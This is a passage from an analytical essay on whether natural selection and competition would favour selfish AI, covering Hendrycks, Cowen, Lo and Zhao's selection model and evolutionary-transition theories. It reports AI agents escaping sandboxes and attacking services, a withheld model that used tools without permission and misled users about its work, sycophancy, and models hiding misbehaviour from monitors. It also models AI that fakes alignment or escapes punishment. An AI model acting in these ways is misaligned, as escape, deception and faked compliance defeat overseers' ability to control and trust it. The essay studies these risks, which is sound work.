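| This side refrains | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| This side gives weapons autonomy | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Each side expects to lose less by choosing autonomy, whatever the enemy does. But if both sides choose it, each expects to lose 0.79 instead of 0.50, and there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one side loses control.

The result depends heavily on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be. If it is more than 5.5 times as bad as defeat, holding back is better whatever the enemy does. Leaders who took Hendrycks's warning seriously enough would therefore have a reason to hold back even without a treaty. The arms race is most likely when leaders underestimate the danger, or when they consider defeat almost as bad as losing control.

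### Why selection might favour selfish traits

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. He expects three selfish traits in particular to help AI systems spread.

Three traits can help an AI system spread. The first is seeming useful. People reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so a model that knows more than they do may get better ratings for confirming their mistakes than for correcting them. The second is being hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one system but has built its daily operations around another, it is more likely to keep the second. This can happen without the AI resisting removal, and banks keep decades-old software for much the same reason. The third is gaining resources and influence, because a system with more of both is better at doing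 whatever its owner wants.

These examples are plausible, but the definition of selfish behavior is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system which automates a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts a system that helps people build more intelligent AI if the new AI is harder to understand. This breadth makes the second premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because software can take people's work without threatening anyone's control over computers, as spreadsheets did with bookkeepers.

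### Why the usual sources of cooperation might fail

Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people from AI.

Animals often help others that are likely to return the favour or that have a good reputation. This works only if both sides have something to offer, and Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer AI systems that are far more capable than they are. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. (Whether AI will go on needing people is a large question in its own right.)

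Animals also help their relatives. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours such help if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the loss to the helper. Between a person and an AI system, r is close to zero, so almost no benefit would be large enough for selection to favour help between them. AI systems may be closely related to one another, and if so, this mechanism would lead them to favour their own kind. Cooperative groups can also outcompete less cooperative ones, but including people would give a group of AI systems an advantage only if the people contributed something.

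Finally, more intelligent systems might discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems would act on them. If each condition independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about a third.

These replies are fairly strong objections to the idea that very capable AI would be kind by default. But most of them apply to AI systems that already choose their own partners and no longer need people. They do little to explain how AI would reach that position, so the argument still depends on the first premise.

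### Cowen's objection

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks draws such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when biology and economics have many. Cowen thinks a model should include two simple facts.

People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. AI is therefore likely to evolve to please people, at least for a while. Most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, though some buyers may want ruthless agents.

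This is a good objection to any account in which selfish AI spreads against its users' wishes, but it is weaker when the AI harms other people. An agent that cuts corners might earn its owner $100 and cost outsiders $300. The owner gains from using it as long as he expects to pay for less than a third of the damage, so buyers would choose the harmful system because it benefits them.

Cowen also considers only how buyers choose AI systems, while much of Hendrycks's argument concerns how competition affects which buyers grow. Suppose a tenth of an industry uses ruthless agents, and these companies grow 5 per cent a year faster than the others. They will make up half of the industry after about 45 years, even if no other company ever wants one. With an advantage of 20 per cent a year, it takes about 12 years. If customers and courts punish ruthlessness enough to make the advantage negative,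 these companies' share of the industry shrinks instead. Neither Cowen nor Hendrycks measures this advantage, though it matters more than most buyers' preferences.

Cowen's second fact is that people can use contracts to give AI systems good incentives. Economists have studied how to pay an agent whose work the employer cannot fully observe. Cowen suggests that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, people might get the best possible result from them. The standard version of this argument requires an agent that can bear losses, but an AI system owns nothing it could lose, and it is unclear whether any payment would matter to it. Cowen adds that people might stop investing in systems that do no work, but they would first have to notice that the systems were doing none, which is the same problem every evaluator has.

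Harris's theory of self-designing AI and Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation are some of the formal models Cowen asked for. Both show that the outcome depends on conditions that a verbal argument can easily miss. But neither includes rival companies choosing among AI systems, which is the part he most wanted.

### Losing influence without selfish AI

People could also lose their influence without any AI system becoming selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought and would fail if they neglected people's needs for long.

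AI could weaken people's influence as both consumers and citizens. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn and spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to reverse. The economy might still grow quickly, so many people could become richer while losing their say in what it produces.

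The same process would reduce selection influence. Customers affect which AI systems spread because companies want their money. In the earlier illustration with two types of AI, the type people prefer declines once people decide less than half of the copying, if people and other forces select with equal strength. A fall in households' share of spending could have a similar effect, even if their preferences stayed the same and everyone remained free to choose.

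Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that the loss might last, because companies that expect AI to take over a job stop training people to do it, and young people stop learning it. A company that later wants to return to human workers may find none.

The first competitors may be people who use AI, rather than AI systems working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that people who use AI could outcompete those who don't. If the work they do with AI also reflects their values less well, important work could move away from human values while a person still appeared to be in charge of it.

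Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of this kind leave out how societies react. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, treat technology as the main cause of social change, and describe a society that slides into disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly long before AI reaches the abilities they fear. The result could be a reversal or a sudden break instead of a steady decline.

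The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and use the state to protect themselves. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state too. But they do not show that this pressure would be stronger than the opposition, and Jedlička is right that they cannot assume it. Timing probably matters most. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so opposition that begins early has much more leverage than the same opposition twenty years later. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but a society can still lose control of a technology after fighting over it.

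### Instrumental succession

AI safety researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) doubts that this applies to current language models, which have no fixed final goal and serve the passing goals of millions of users. He also sees little sign in AI of the usual conditions for natural selection, such as large populations, a regular source of new variation, and generations that are born and die.

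In Estep's account, companies do all of this on the AI's behalf. They guard a model's weights against theft, prevent rivals from imitating it, improve it, and buy chips and electricity for it. They do so for commercial reasons, whatever the model is like. As AI takes over more of this work, it gradually picks up the company's habits of protecting and expanding the system, without anyone deciding that it should. Estep compares this to a car whose computer learns from everything the driver does and takes over one task after another until the driver's controls no longer work.

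His doubts about natural selection are reasonable for the largest models, because a handful of companies release only a few each year. They apply less well to self-editing agents such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced many variants in two weeks. The two accounts also differ on what would happen if a single company had no rivals. The pressure Hendrycks describes would largely disappear, but the company would still have reasons to protect its AI and delegate work to it.

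The weakest step is the last, in which the habits pass to the AI. A model that does security work may learn how to protect a model without becoming inclined to protect itself. Estep attributes the reported cases of self-preservation to imitation of human writing. He is also less pessimistic than Hendrycks, since he thinks succession could lead to a close partnership between people and AI. But he wonders whether, late in the process, companies would still want to switch off a system that ran critical infrastructure. For now, a model's company decides whether to protect and expand it, and can also decide to stop.

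### A promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

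A company has some reason not to pause alone. If it is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year, the more capable AI arrives at most two months later than it otherwise would. For most of the pause, the company loses ground without delaying the danger further. But every company near the front can reason the same way, so all of them may continue even if all would prefer to stop together. Proposals to coordinate the pace of development try to address this problem.

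The change is good evidence for Hendrycks's first premise. No rival or government forced Anthropic to make it, and the company remained free to pause, but competition influenced the decision through what Anthropic expected others to do. It provides much less evidence about the second premise, because a weaker promise does not show that Anthropic's models became more selfish. The change affected who selects AI systems by giving competitors' speed more weight in a decision that Anthropic had previously tied to its own safeguards.

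### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services in July, it paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does, were still on hold. OpenAI said that meeting stricter security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

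In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, the company had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new setup, which includes fully offline environments.

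A pause alone delays the next model but doesn't change what it is like. The repairs could have a more lasting effect. If an agent scores better by escaping its environment, training makes escape more likely, so closing the escape routes also removes a reward for looking for them. It is unclear how well this worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

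OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the planned October release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done.

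This is a real case of the unfavourable correlation that Müller and colleagues worry about, since greater persistence came with less controllability. However, the correlation does not seem fixed, because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, respected more safety limits overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Here the company selected against a model that was better in one commercially valuable respect, which counts against any claim that competition always decides the outcome. But it was not a very hard test of restraint. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work, so caution was largely in the company's commercial interest, as Cowen would expect. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose faults mostly harmed other people.

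Origo also reports that OpenAI can use GPT-6.1 Astra's base for further training, so later models may come from it even though it would have no customers itself. Whether those models inherit its faults depends on whether the new training removes the behaviour or only makes it harder for the tests to detect.

### The model that users wanted back

Users select AI systems too, often without meaning to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. People soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because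 users in a trial had seemed to like it.

A small change in how training signals are weighted can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose a flattering answer gains 2 points from user ratings and loses 1 point under the main signal. Training then favours flattery whenever user ratings have more than a third of the total weight, so raising their weight from 30 to 40 per cent would switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it.

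In 2023, Hendrycks had warned that something like this would happen, and Cowen had also expected it but found it reassuring. Through millions of quick ratings, users selected a model that pleased them, though many of them might have objected if asked whether they wanted to be flattered. Once they saw what the ratings had produced, users complained publicly, which helped to reverse the result.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o again, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer as well. Hendrycks had warned that people who depend on AI for company would resist switching it off. Users' attachment was enough to keep GPT-4o available for another six months, without the model having to plan for its own survival.

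OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The company could do this because it alone held the weights. If it had published them, a few determined users could have kept the model running for as long as they liked. But earlier protests had already affected GPT-5, which far more people used, so users influenced the successor's traits more than the survival of the model they wanted to save.

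## Would AI that depends on people be selected to benefit them?

AI systems still depend on people to fund them, repair them and supply their chips and electricity. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for this reason, but dependence doesn't guarantee benefit. A tapeworm depends completely on its host and does nothing for it. In their paper on the coexistence of humans and AI, Lo and Zhao examine Butler's idea with a mathematical model. They find that dependence can favour AI that benefits people, but only if people give more help to the systems that benefit them than to other systems.

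### Why general benefits are not enough

The individual in Lo and Zhao's model is an AI instance, defined as the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they take to last between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance can either put all its earnings into making more instances (the self-directed action) or spend a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as public health work (the aligned action). Each lineage passes on its aligned share, the proportion of its instances that take the aligned action, to the next generation.

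Suppose that aligned work makes people richer, and that they spend the money on data centres that every lineage can use. If c is 0.10, a lineage that always helps people still leaves 10 per cent fewer offspring in each generation than a lineage that never does. After 20 generations, its size relative to its rival's has fallen to about 12 per cent of what it was at the start. The size of the benefit doesn't change this, because data centres that doubled the helpful lineage's growth would double its rival's too. In Price's equation, a benefit that multiplies every system's fitness by the same factor cancels out of the selection term.

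### Insurance against shared failures

Selection can favour alignment only if people give some of their help specifically to aligned systems. In the model, people can help by rewarding instances in normal times or restoring them after a failure. The instances of a lineage share the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can affect all of them at once. Lo and Zhao call such an event a shock. After a shock, an instance leaves offspring only if people restore it or the lineage can restore itself.

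Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2025, when users persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. But they wanted it back because they liked it, which does not necessarily mean it had benefited them.

The table below applies the model to an imaginary lineage of 100 instances. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 offspring on average and an aligned one leaves 1.35. Each generation has a 2 per cent chance of a shock, after which people restore every aligned instance and no others.

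| Aligned instances out of 100 | Size after a normal generation | Size after a shock | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | Dies out at the first shock |
| 20 | 147 | 20 | 41% |
| 100 | 135 | 100 | 34% |

The mixed lineage grows fastest in the long run. Its aligned instances slow its growth slightly in most generations but save it from extinction in a bad one. People do not have to bargain with the AI systems or persuade them, because lineages without aligned instances die out.

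### How much alignment selection favours

If people restore AI systems but give them no rewards in normal times, the aligned share of the fastest-growing lineage is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance of a shock in each AI generation.
- c is the cost of the aligned action, as a fraction of what an instance earns in a normal generation.
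- s is people's targeting accuracy. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 if people never make a mistake. If they choose at random, r is 0, the formula does not apply, and selection favours no alignment at all.
- h_A is the number of offspring an instance leaves after a shock without human help.
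- h_H is the number of additional offspring it leaves if people restore it.

The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of alignment. The term with 1 − s subtracts the help that people mistakenly give to self-directed systems, which get the protection without bearing that cost. The term with h_A/h_H subtracts what AI can do for itself.

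With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, perfect targeting gives an aligned share of 0.20. The share is about 0.15 if people restore the right systems 95 per cent of the time, and about 0.10 if people make no mistakes but AI can do a tenth as much restoring as they can. With both changes, it falls to about 0.04. Selection favours no alignment once people's accuracy falls below about 86 per cent, or once AI can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can.

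Even in the best of these results, four fifths of AI activity remains self-directed, because shocks are rare and insurance against them is worth little. Rewards in normal times can have a far larger effect. Suppose people also give the instances they favour a reward worth a fraction B of normal earnings. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours full alignment if rB ≥ c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, except that r measures targeting instead of relatedness. At 95 per cent targeting accuracy and c = 0.10, a reward of about 11 per cent of normal earnings is enough.

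Customers already reward helpful AI systems by paying for them, but they pay for what benefits themselves. To favour AI that benefits people in general, someone would have to pay for benefits to everyone else.

The formula also assumes that the instances of a lineage act independently, so that 20 aligned instances out of 100 can protect the lineage. But copies of one model share the same weights and may well act alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case, in which all instances of a lineage act identically in each generation. A few aligned instances then cannot protect the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, the favoured share drops from 0.15 to zero. People would need an accuracy of about 99.4 per cent to make full alignment the better strategy.

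### How AI could come to need less help

A lineage can protect itself by investing in its own ability to recover, for instance through backup systems that restart without people. Alignment yields rh_H/c units of restoration for each unit of earnings given up, which is 9 units with 95 per cent accuracy, c = 0.10 and h_H = 1. Selection favours alignment and no investment in self-recovery as long as such investment yields less than alignment does per unit of earnings. Once it yields more, the aligned share drops abruptly to zero, so people might see little warning as the technology improves.

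Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems, for instance because they have a limited number of engineers, each instance gets less help as the number of instances grows. In the example with perfect targeting, AI does a tenth as much restoring as people, and the aligned share is about 0.10. If the number of instances doubles, human help per instance halves, so AI can do a fifth as much restoring as people, and the aligned share falls to almost zero. This would not happen with a repair that helps any number of copies at once, such as a software patch.

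### Why people might stop checking

Someone has to make the effort to find out which systems are aligned. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check before they help and those who help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, the people who check spend effort that the others don't. In the model, they leave fewer descendants, so checking eventually disappears, and so does alignment.

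The outcome can be better if the people who check keep some of the benefit, but enough people must check. When few do, AI is not aligned, so checking benefits no one. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection favours unaligned AI unless more than about 71 per cent of people check, even if checkers never make mistakes.

It would be odd to take this part of the model literally, since children do not inherit the habit of auditing software from their parents and natural selection among people takes centuries. But free riding does not depend on genes. A company that pays for thorough tests of the AI it buys bears the whole cost, while its competitors also benefit if developers respond by improving their products. Societies have solved many problems of this kind through institutions, such as tax-funded food inspection, so that shoppers don't have to test food themselves. Lo and Zhao accept that human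 responses may depend on more complex institutions than their model includes.

### Enough alignment for people to survive

The aligned share that selection favours is the one that makes AI grow fastest, and nothing guarantees that it is enough for people. In the model, aligned activity raises the growth rate of the human population by an amount β₊ and self-directed activity lowers it by β₋. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If they can grow without limit, the share people need in the long run is

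f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

People need at least half of AI activity to be aligned if aligned activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and at least a third if it does twice as much good. A share of 0.20 would be too low in both cases. If the effects have a ceiling, the required share is somewhat lower, because people's own population growth makes up for part of the harm.

Suppose AI can outgrow people without their help. If the favoured share is above the required share, both populations in the model grow indefinitely. If it is below, the human population eventually declines to zero, though it may first grow for a long time while AI is too scarce to do much harm.

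People are safer if AI cannot restore itself at all. As the number of people falls, so does their ability to restore AI after shocks. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm, so people can recover. Butler was therefore partly right about this case, because AI's complete dependence on people prevents it from wiping them out, even when it does not make AI kind.

If people's ability to restore AI grows with their numbers, the result can depend on luck. More people can give more help, which makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and more alignment helps the human population grow. Meanwhile, the AI population also grows, which increases the harm from self-directed activity. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and rules, changing only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent, alignment passed the required share within ten human generations, after which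 people were safe.

The paper shows one run in which people prevailed and one in which they died out. The first human generation had five shocks in the run where people prevailed and only one in the other. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI until the human population had increased.

The 52 per cent figure depends on the assumptions chosen, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. To test how much the assumptions matter, Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no rewards and no self-restoration. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 per cent of them. This rose to 99.7 per cent when they moved four of the ranges in people's favour, making shocks more frequent, targeting more accurate, alignment less burdensome and the required share lower. With the original ranges and a reward of 20 per cent, it was 36.4 per cent.

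### Punishing AI that does not comply

People can also act more directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the fraction of its offspring that such a system loses. They compare four types of AI. A compliant type does the aligned work and gives up 10 per cent of its offspring to do so. A self-directed type risks being detected by evaluators. A "display" type behaves selfishly but gives up 15 per cent of its offspring to appear aligned, and an "escape" type gives up 20 per cent to copy itself where people cannot punish it. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the compliant and self-directed systems, and the example has no shocks or rewards.

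The table shows how many offspring each type leaves for every 100 that an unpunished self-directed system would leave.

| Type | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91 | 73 | 19 |
| Compliant | 89 | 87 | 82 |
| Display | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Escape | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Genuine compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A weaker penalty does not make up for the disadvantage of complying. A stronger one harms compliant systems more, because evaluators punish some of them by mistake but never punish systems that only appear aligned.

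Better evaluation widens the range. If ε is the error rate and d is the cost of the cheaper way to avoid punishment, the upper limit on the penalty is

(d − c)/(ε(1 − c)).

When the error rate is 5 per cent instead of 10, this limit is above 1, so compliance does best under any penalty stronger than about 0.11. No penalty favours compliance when the error rate is 30 per cent, or at any error rate if appearing aligned takes less effort than being aligned. For people who want to keep their influence, accurate tests therefore probably matter more than severe punishment.

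The assumption that fakes always pass is pessimistic, since evaluators who caught some of them could use stronger penalties. But systems sometimes respond to punishment by hiding what they do. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

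To penalise AI, people must also be able to manage without it. A company that cannot operate for a day without a system can hardly threaten to switch it off. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao treat this independence as insurance, which puts people at a disadvantage in normal times but protects them when AI fails. The rarer these failures are, the less selection favours independence.

In one example, penalties are strong enough to favour compliance only if more than 40 per cent of people are independent. With 50 AI generations per human generation, staying independent is the better choice for everyone if AI fails in one generation out of 100. If it fails in only one out of 500, the favoured independent share is about 32 per cent, which is too low for people to enforce compliance. More reliable AI would therefore weaken human control in this model, because people would have less reason to keep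 the skills that control requires.

### When control ends

Lo and Zhao also ask what would happen if people got the AI they wanted and then lost the power to restrict its copying. If people then helped all systems equally, alignment would again be purely a disadvantage. With c = 0.05 and 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems would fall to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, of its starting value in one human generation.

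How much of the population this affects depends on how thoroughly people had removed self-directed systems before control ended. If the two types were equally common at that point, aligned systems would make up about 7 per cent of the population one human generation later. If self-directed systems made up only 1 per cent at that point, aligned systems would still make up about 88 per cent a generation later.

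Alignment lasts longer if people keep favouring aligned systems when they restore AI. In three sets of simulations where people did this, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation, but later settled between 0.20 and 0.48, typically after 12 to 45 human generations. In one set, it ended below the share that people needed to survive. People could therefore see AI behave well for decades after losing control of it and wrongly conclude that they no longer needed control.

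### How far to trust the model

Most of these numbers should be taken only as illustrations. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for that purpose, and they know of no record of real failures from which anyone could estimate p. Their paper is a draft from November 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several results and to prepare drafts, which they reviewed and edited.

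The model also covers only behaviour, not goals. A system that helped people only until it could manage without them would count as aligned in the meantime. The model also leaves out companies, which do most of the copying today and can drop a product overnight if it embarrasses them. The simplest result, that selection cannot favour helpful AI if unhelpful AI gets the same benefits, depends least on these choices.

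### Could people and AI become one individual?

Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as two populations that affect each other. In a 2025 opinion piece in PNAS, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that selection would act on them together, as a single evolutionary individual.

Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Separate genes once joined to form chromosomes, single cells evolved into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection must come to act mainly on the whole, and the parts must lose the ability to reproduce independently, so cooperation alone is not enough. The new individual need not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*,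 treats what would make people and AI one cognitive individual as a further question.

Rainey and Hochberg's main example is the complex cell, the kind that makes up all animals and plants. It began as a partnership between two microbes, one of which evolved into the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) quotes their description of an AI that could play a similar part in society. It would be spread through human institutions and never copy itself, but it would persist, coordinate people and probably modify its own code in response to feedback.

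The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg regard as early signs of a transition in which people and AI form a new individual. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI that then changes how they behave, and many may soon find it hard to manage without it. These are signs of dependence, but people have depended on language for far longer without forming a new individual with it. A transition would also require the combination of people and AI to reproduce.

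### How a partnership could begin to reproduce

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a group's surroundings can make it reproduce even if it cannot do so by itself. He calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with two kinds of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Two colleagues put a mixed community in each of 60 wells. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria took over everywhere because they grew faster. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both colours were still present after 35 rounds.

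Only the experimenters' choices tied the red and green bacteria together, yet selection on whole communities stopped one kind from displacing the other. Rainey thinks that society could do the same for people and AI. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child received a copy of the algorithms on its parents' devices, pairs of people and AI would differ from one another, reproduce and pass on their traits together.

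This arrangement would largely solve the problem Lo and Zhao identify. An AI that spread only through the children of one family would lose copies if it harmed that family, and would gain little from the help other systems gave other families. Today, the same few models serve many millions of people, and a model's success hardly depends on what happens to any one person. But selection among families would be very slow. AI could go through dozens of generations within a single human generation, so its traits would mostly depend on what happened during that time.

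In Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the question is how something that a species makes for itself could become part of a new individual. What matters is whether offspring reliably inherit it as part of the system that produces them. He describes three possibilities:

- AI persists without reproducing, much as current language models do. It may change which people have children, but people and AI do not form a lineage together.
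- AI reproduces independently and forms partnerships with people. The partners may have conflicting interests, so they need ways to punish cheats or choose better partners, as many organisms that live together do.
- Children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest way in which a tool could become part of a new individual.

A species' own products can also harm it. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as an animal's cells and now spread from one animal to another as independent lineages. These cancers are more like the feral AI that Boudry and Müller discuss than like a partnership.

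Companies may provide a faster route than families. They vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system that someone could copy to a new place, where it would recruit new people. The market would then select among combinations of AI and business. Schönfeldt also focuses on organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, partly because it remains unclear how people and replicating AI lineages would otherwise come under this kind of selection.

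Franchises already copy much of a business in this way, and a successful one can open many branches within a few years. An AI that ran a franchise might also choose its staff. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, which would almost reverse the relationship between breeder and animal.

*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that Rainey's paper sets out the conditions under which a transition could be recognised but does not predict one. People and AI do not yet meet those conditions.

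### What people would give up

In every known transition, the parts have lost much of their autonomy. In the Max Planck Institute's account of the 2025 proposal, Hochberg says that a transition between people and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, he is describing the stability of the whole. Mitochondria have lost most of the genes their ancestors had, and the cell's nucleus now largely controls them. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

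Mitochondria have been extremely successful in the sense that they live in nearly all complex cells. People could likewise be numerous and well cared for as part of an individual made up of people and AI, yet have little say in what it became. Rainey also worries that someone could manipulate such a transition maliciously. Whoever set the rules for which pairs of people and AI could reproduce would, in effect, be breeding people.

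The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency. These aims may conflict, because in Lo and Zhao's model people influence AI through their ability to help one system and abandon another. If people and AI could only reproduce together, they would have much less reason to harm each other, but people could no longer withhold help without harming themselves.

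## Would machines evolve towards their own physical needs whatever people choose?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people are fairly safe from AI that cannot restore itself after a failure, and much less safe from AI that can. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the research programme AI Safety Camp, go much further. They argue that AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its makers had given it. They call this substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material and machinery a system runs on, which means chips, power and factories for AI and living tissue for people.

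### From side effects to extinction

Ellen set out the argument on the internet forum LessWrong in *The Control Problem* (2023), and credits Landry with all of the technical reasoning. It concerns what he calls self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning AI together with the mines, power stations and factories that supply it, once they can produce their own spare parts and keep learning without human help. Nothing like this exists yet, since people still make the chips and supply the power. Ellen thinks of such machinery as a population of parts, including programs, chips and robots, because parts wear out and their replacements are never quite the same. The argument then has four steps:

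1. The parts have countless physical effects on their surroundings.
2. No control system built into the machinery can detect and correct all of these effects.
3. Some of the effects it misses help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply, so those parts and their effects become more common.
4. Machines and people need different conditions, so the accumulated effects eventually kill everyone.

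A cooling valve might leak a little of a chemical that protects nearby machines from rust, without the control system measuring the leak. Factories with leaky valves would break down less often, so they would build more machines with the same valves. The chemical would spread even though no person or AI had decided to release it, and if it were poisonous, it would endanger people.

Ellen's example of conflicting needs is temperature. Making chips involves heating material above 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when they are very cold, while a human body needs something close to room temperature throughout its life. But he says the example is misleading, because temperature is easy to measure and control. He worries more about the countless subtler conditions that machinery might come to need.

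Ellen thinks good goals, which people usually expect to make an AI safe, address only half of the problem. AI systems with almost any goal tend to gather resources, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. This tendency works through a system's plans, so better goals might remove it. Substrate-needs convergence would work through whichever parts happened to persist, so it would affect even an AI with entirely benevolent plans.

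Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats like the smell of cat urine. Cats eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces in the cats. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it. Machine variants could be even harder to remove, because a variant that helped the machinery grow would not harm its host. Ellen writes that, in evolutionary terms, people whose safety rules held the machinery back would be the parasites.

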